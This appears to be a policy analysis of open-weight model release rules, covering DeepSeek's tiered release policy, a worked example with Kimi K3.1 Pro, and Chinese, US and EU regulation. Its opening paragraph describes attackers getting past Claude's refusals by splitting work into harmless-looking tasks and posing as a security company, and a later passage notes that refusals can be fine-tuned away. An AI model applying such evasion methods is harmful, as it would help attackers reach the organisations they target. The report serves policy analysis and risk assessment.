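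Closed models have been misused too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got around Claude's refusals by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and posing as a security company. Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the attack, but they enabled the company to detect it and end it by banning the accounts. Anthropic also warned the targets.

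None of these three cases establishes that an attacker ran the weights privately. This is only weak evidence that private use is rare, because investigators often learn which model an attacker used from the provider's records, and a private copy leaves no such records. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with private copies. If investigators identify the model in 20 of the hosted attacks and one of the private ones, the public record will show 20 hosted cases for every private one, even though the true numbers are equal.

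The cost of running large models is a better reason to think that private misuse was still limited. Running Kimi K3 takes about 20 large processors, whereas anyone with an account can use a hosted model. Attackers who can get what they need from a hosted model have little reason to pay for that hardware. If hosts became stricter, more attackers would have a reason to pay for it.

### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

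DeepSeek posted its policy summary on the evening of 3 December. By the next day it had taken the file down, according to the news site 观察者网, which worked from copies other people had saved. The site gives no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek withdrew the policy, was revising it or had posted it too early. This report describes the version posted on 3 December.

DeepSeek offers its models through its website and API, and also as downloadable weights, mostly under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Under the policy, a model that DeepSeek has approved for its own service needs a second approval before anyone can download it.

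Both decisions cover four kinds of danger: hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. The last answer can differ between the hosted and downloaded versions, so DeepSeek switches off its service-level safeguards when it tests any model it plans to publish. The shutdown script figures, 40% and 12%, indicate how much a test of the hosted version alone could miss.

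刘 (2026) explains the reason for the second question in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that is able to deceive people from one that is also inclined to. The distinction makes sense for loss of control, since most users will never change a model's inclinations on purpose. It is less reassuring for weapons or hacking, where the danger comes from a person who wants to use the ability and can fine-tune the model to change its inclinations.

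DeepSeek then compares the model with two groups, the strongest downloadable models and the leading models available only through a controlled interface. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek makes this comparison separately for each kind of danger and ignores the model's overall ranking. So a model with mediocre average scores can still reach the highest tier for hacking.

| Tier | The model's level for one kind of danger | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
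|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At least level with the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without service-level safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least level with the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, recorded internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

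A *red line* is a level of danger that no release may reach. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines five kinds. Each depends on where people use the model, who might cause the harm and what ability would make it possible. At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release, such as changes to the training data.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also keeps the people who run safety evaluations separate from those who manage releases. This protects the evaluation results, but the final decision still rests with a committee of employees, some of whom come from the teams that want the model released.

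The policy is a large step for a company that had said little in public about dangerous abilities. DeepSeek promises to state with each future model which dangers it assessed, what it found and why it decided to publish. But the policy contains no numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. An outsider could therefore check that DeepSeek had followed the procedure, but not that the margin was wide enough. METR had the same difficulty with gpt-oss because OpenAI had not published its threshold.

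Testing without filters also falls short of a worst-case test, because it leaves in place the refusals that an attacker would train away. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss showed that refusals can hide much of what a model can do. A policy that included hostile fine-tuning in the test would give a better idea of what DeepSeek was releasing. DeepSeek lists licence and usage terms among its safeguards, but the MIT licence adds little protection because it forbids no particular use.

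### One model through the tiers

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful hypothetical test of DeepSeek's tiers because a lot of evidence about the model's hacking ability is public. Its developer, Moonshot, is not bound by DeepSeek's policy.

| Evidence about hacking | Compared with | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's exploit test, released version (81%) | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, open-weight (85.7%) | L1 |
| Moonshot's exploit test, version trained on hacking data (90.5%) | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, open-weight (85.7%) | L2 or L3 |
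| AISI's attacks on networks | GPT-6 Astra, which completed Zero Energy | L2 |
| AISI's attacks on networks | Claude Mythos 5, which performed about as well | L3 |

On Moonshot's own test, removing hacking data lowers the model from L2 or higher to L1, which allows release after an ordinary assessment. If the test has only 21 tasks, one more success would have given the released version the same score as V4.1-Flash and triggered a red-line analysis and a committee vote.

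The same model ranks higher on AISI's network tests, because no other open-weight model had reached that level. It counts as L3 if the closed reference is Mythos 5, and as L2 if it is the stronger GPT-6 Astra. A developer that wanted easy approval could choose the exploit test, while a cautious one would use the highest tier from any good test. The cautious developer would need the network results before publishing the weights, rather than a few weeks after.

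At L2, Moonshot would have had to analyse the red lines. K3.1 Pro had broken into one simulated network from outside but never into Zero Energy, so whether it crossed the red line would depend on where that line is set. The model is arguably over the line if it is set at any successful attack on a company with up-to-date software, but has some margin left if it is set at attacks on well-defended networks with active staff. Reasonable people could disagree about which to choose, so it matters that DeepSeek does not plan to publish its full reasoning.

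Under the policy, DeepSeek should also consider a staged release for L2 models. Moonshot similarly hosted K3.1 Pro for a while before publishing the weights. This kind of delay gives outsiders time to test a model, but it helps only if the developer waits for the results and is willing to change its plans.

### When every developer measures itself against the others

Relative tiers can drift as other developers release models. A model in DeepSeek's lowest tier, L1, has to be weaker than the strongest one already available, so L1 releases can never raise the maximum capability. They therefore avoid the usual objection to judging releases by marginal risk, which is that many small increases add up. If every developer followed the policy, each increase in what open-weight models can do would come from an L2 or L3 release, supported by a red-line analysis.

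The scheme has a problem if one developer does not follow it. Suppose hacking ability is scored out of 100, the best open-weight model scores 50, the best closed model scores 80 and the red line is at 75. Suppose also that DeepSeek has a model that scores 70, which puts it in L2. Under the red-line analysis, a margin of five points is too narrow, so DeepSeek withholds the weights. If a less careful company then publishes a model that scores 78, DeepSeek's unchanged model moves to L1. A model that scored 77 would also belong in L1, even though it is past the red line.

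Two parts of DeepSeek's policy could still stop such a release. DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and its risk estimates must include a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. It is hard to say how much these would count against the argument that a stronger model is already available. A simple fix would be to require the red-line analysis at every tier, so that a rival's release could change the amount of paperwork without changing the limit.

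The upper boundary moves too. If the best closed model improves from 80 to 95, an open-weight model at 82 drops from L3 to L2, and DeepSeek no longer has to document a margin for it. The open-weight model is no safer than before, unless defenders have used the better closed model to repair their systems. Conversely, the policy becomes stricter if closed developers pause. In late November Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. If every closed developer did that while open-weight developers carried on, more open-weight models would reach L3.

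Government rules have used the same kind of comparison. A US export rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted those weaker than the best open-weight model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies stop applying its security measures to a model that is less capable than one that can already be downloaded. These exemptions are sensible, since there is little point in protecting a model's weights when those of a better model are public. But they let the least cautious of the capable developers greatly influence what all the others are obliged to do.

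### What China's rules cover

China regulates AI mainly as a service. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. They call for supervision by category and level of risk. A national standards committee built on this in September 2025 with a framework that grades risks by a system's use, capability and scale of deployment. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. They can therefore cover a public chatbot in China that runs on downloaded weights, but they do not cover private copies or users abroad.

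Export controls could apply earlier, at publication. China has required licences for exporting certain AI technologies, including some recommendation algorithms, since 2020. If the government extended this requirement to the weights of advanced models, a company would need permission before uploading them to a site such as Hugging Face. This could keep the next Kimi or DeepSeek model from leaving the country, because few companies can train such models and all of them depend on the state's goodwill. It would not restrict Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people outside China already have.

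Such a rule would also remove much of the benefit Chinese companies have gained from open weights. Meinhardt and Nong describe how these models have spread around the world, and this may change which countries rely on whose technology. A government that wants that influence has a reason to let releases continue, but worries about foreign attackers or giving away an advantage are reasons to stop them.

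### The American debate on Chinese models

In the United States, the debate has been as much about where a model comes from as about whether its weights are open. Critics of DeepSeek in Congress have accused it of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers and copying American models. The objection about data applies only to the app and the hosted service, since a company that runs the weights on its own servers sends nothing to DeepSeek. Censorship is a better argument against the weights because it comes with every copy, as CAISI's tests of K2 Thinking showed. Users can reduce it by fine-tuning, however.

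Several bills introduced in 2025 would have kept Chinese models off government devices or out of federal agencies. Senator Josh Hawley made a much broader proposal in January 2025 to ban the import of AI technology from China, and critics warned that people who downloaded DeepSeek's weights might face prison. An agency can enforce a ban by searching its own machines and deleting the files. A ban on private downloads would be much harder to enforce because the government would have to find copies on millions of computers, and attackers abroad would ignore it.

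American policy has been more favorable to the country's own open-weight models. The export rule of January 2025 did not restrict published weights, and the government withdrew the rule that May. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration encouraged American developers to release open-weight models, partly so that other countries would build on them instead of Chinese ones. It also directed the government to examine Chinese models for censorship.

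The Hugging Face breach complicates the case for banning Chinese weights. Hugging Face, an American company under attack by American models, could not use another American company's models to investigate, so it relied on a Chinese one. If Congress had banned Chinese weights before July, Hugging Face would have had to find another open-weight model, and the strongest ones at the time were Chinese. A ban would be easier to justify if American developers published equally capable models, or if defenders had reliable access to closed ones.

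### Open models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act partly exempts open-weight developers. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models, but those that publish the weights under a free and open-source licence can skip most of this. They still have to respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

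The exemption does not apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate smaller models because of their abilities. Providers of these models, open or closed, must test them (including with adversarial methods), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

Mixture-of-experts models can stay below that line for longer than their size suggests. Training takes roughly six calculations for each active parameter and each token:

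calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, including K2's pre-training. That took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a little over half of the threshold. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Since Moonshot used nearly twice that many for K2.5, K3 almost certainly counts as a model with systemic risk.

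K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption anyway. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require a separate agreement for certain commercial uses, and Moonshot requires one from large hosts. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such condition.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But Moonshot could not fully recall K3, because it has no way to remove the model from private computers. The Commission therefore has the most influence before release, when a developer that wants European customers has to show that it tested the model and reduced the risks.

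Modified copies fall largely outside this system. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a model usually becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used for the original. Removing K3's refusals would take a tiny fraction of that, so the person who did it would have none of a provider's duties. Moonshot could not control the modified version either. Criminal law would still apply to anyone who used it for an attack.

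| Measure | Who has to comply | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules on AI services | Companies serving the public in mainland China | Apply to public services that run on them, not to private use |
| A Chinese export licence for weights | Developers in China | None |
| A US ban for federal agencies | The agencies | Agencies delete their own copies |
| A US ban on imports | Anyone in the United States | Hard to enforce against private users, and none abroad |
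| EU duties for models with systemic risk | The original provider | None on private machines |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Companies that rent out processors | Can stop or expose use on rented machines |

Identity checks, in the last row, are the only measure listed that could affect people who already have the weights. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some who train large models. A similar rule for people who run large models could limit private use of Kimi K3, since few people own 20 suitable processors and most would have to rent them. The rule would need other countries' cooperation, because an attacker could rent processors abroad. It would also not cover small models such as gpt-oss-20b, which people can run on their own computers.
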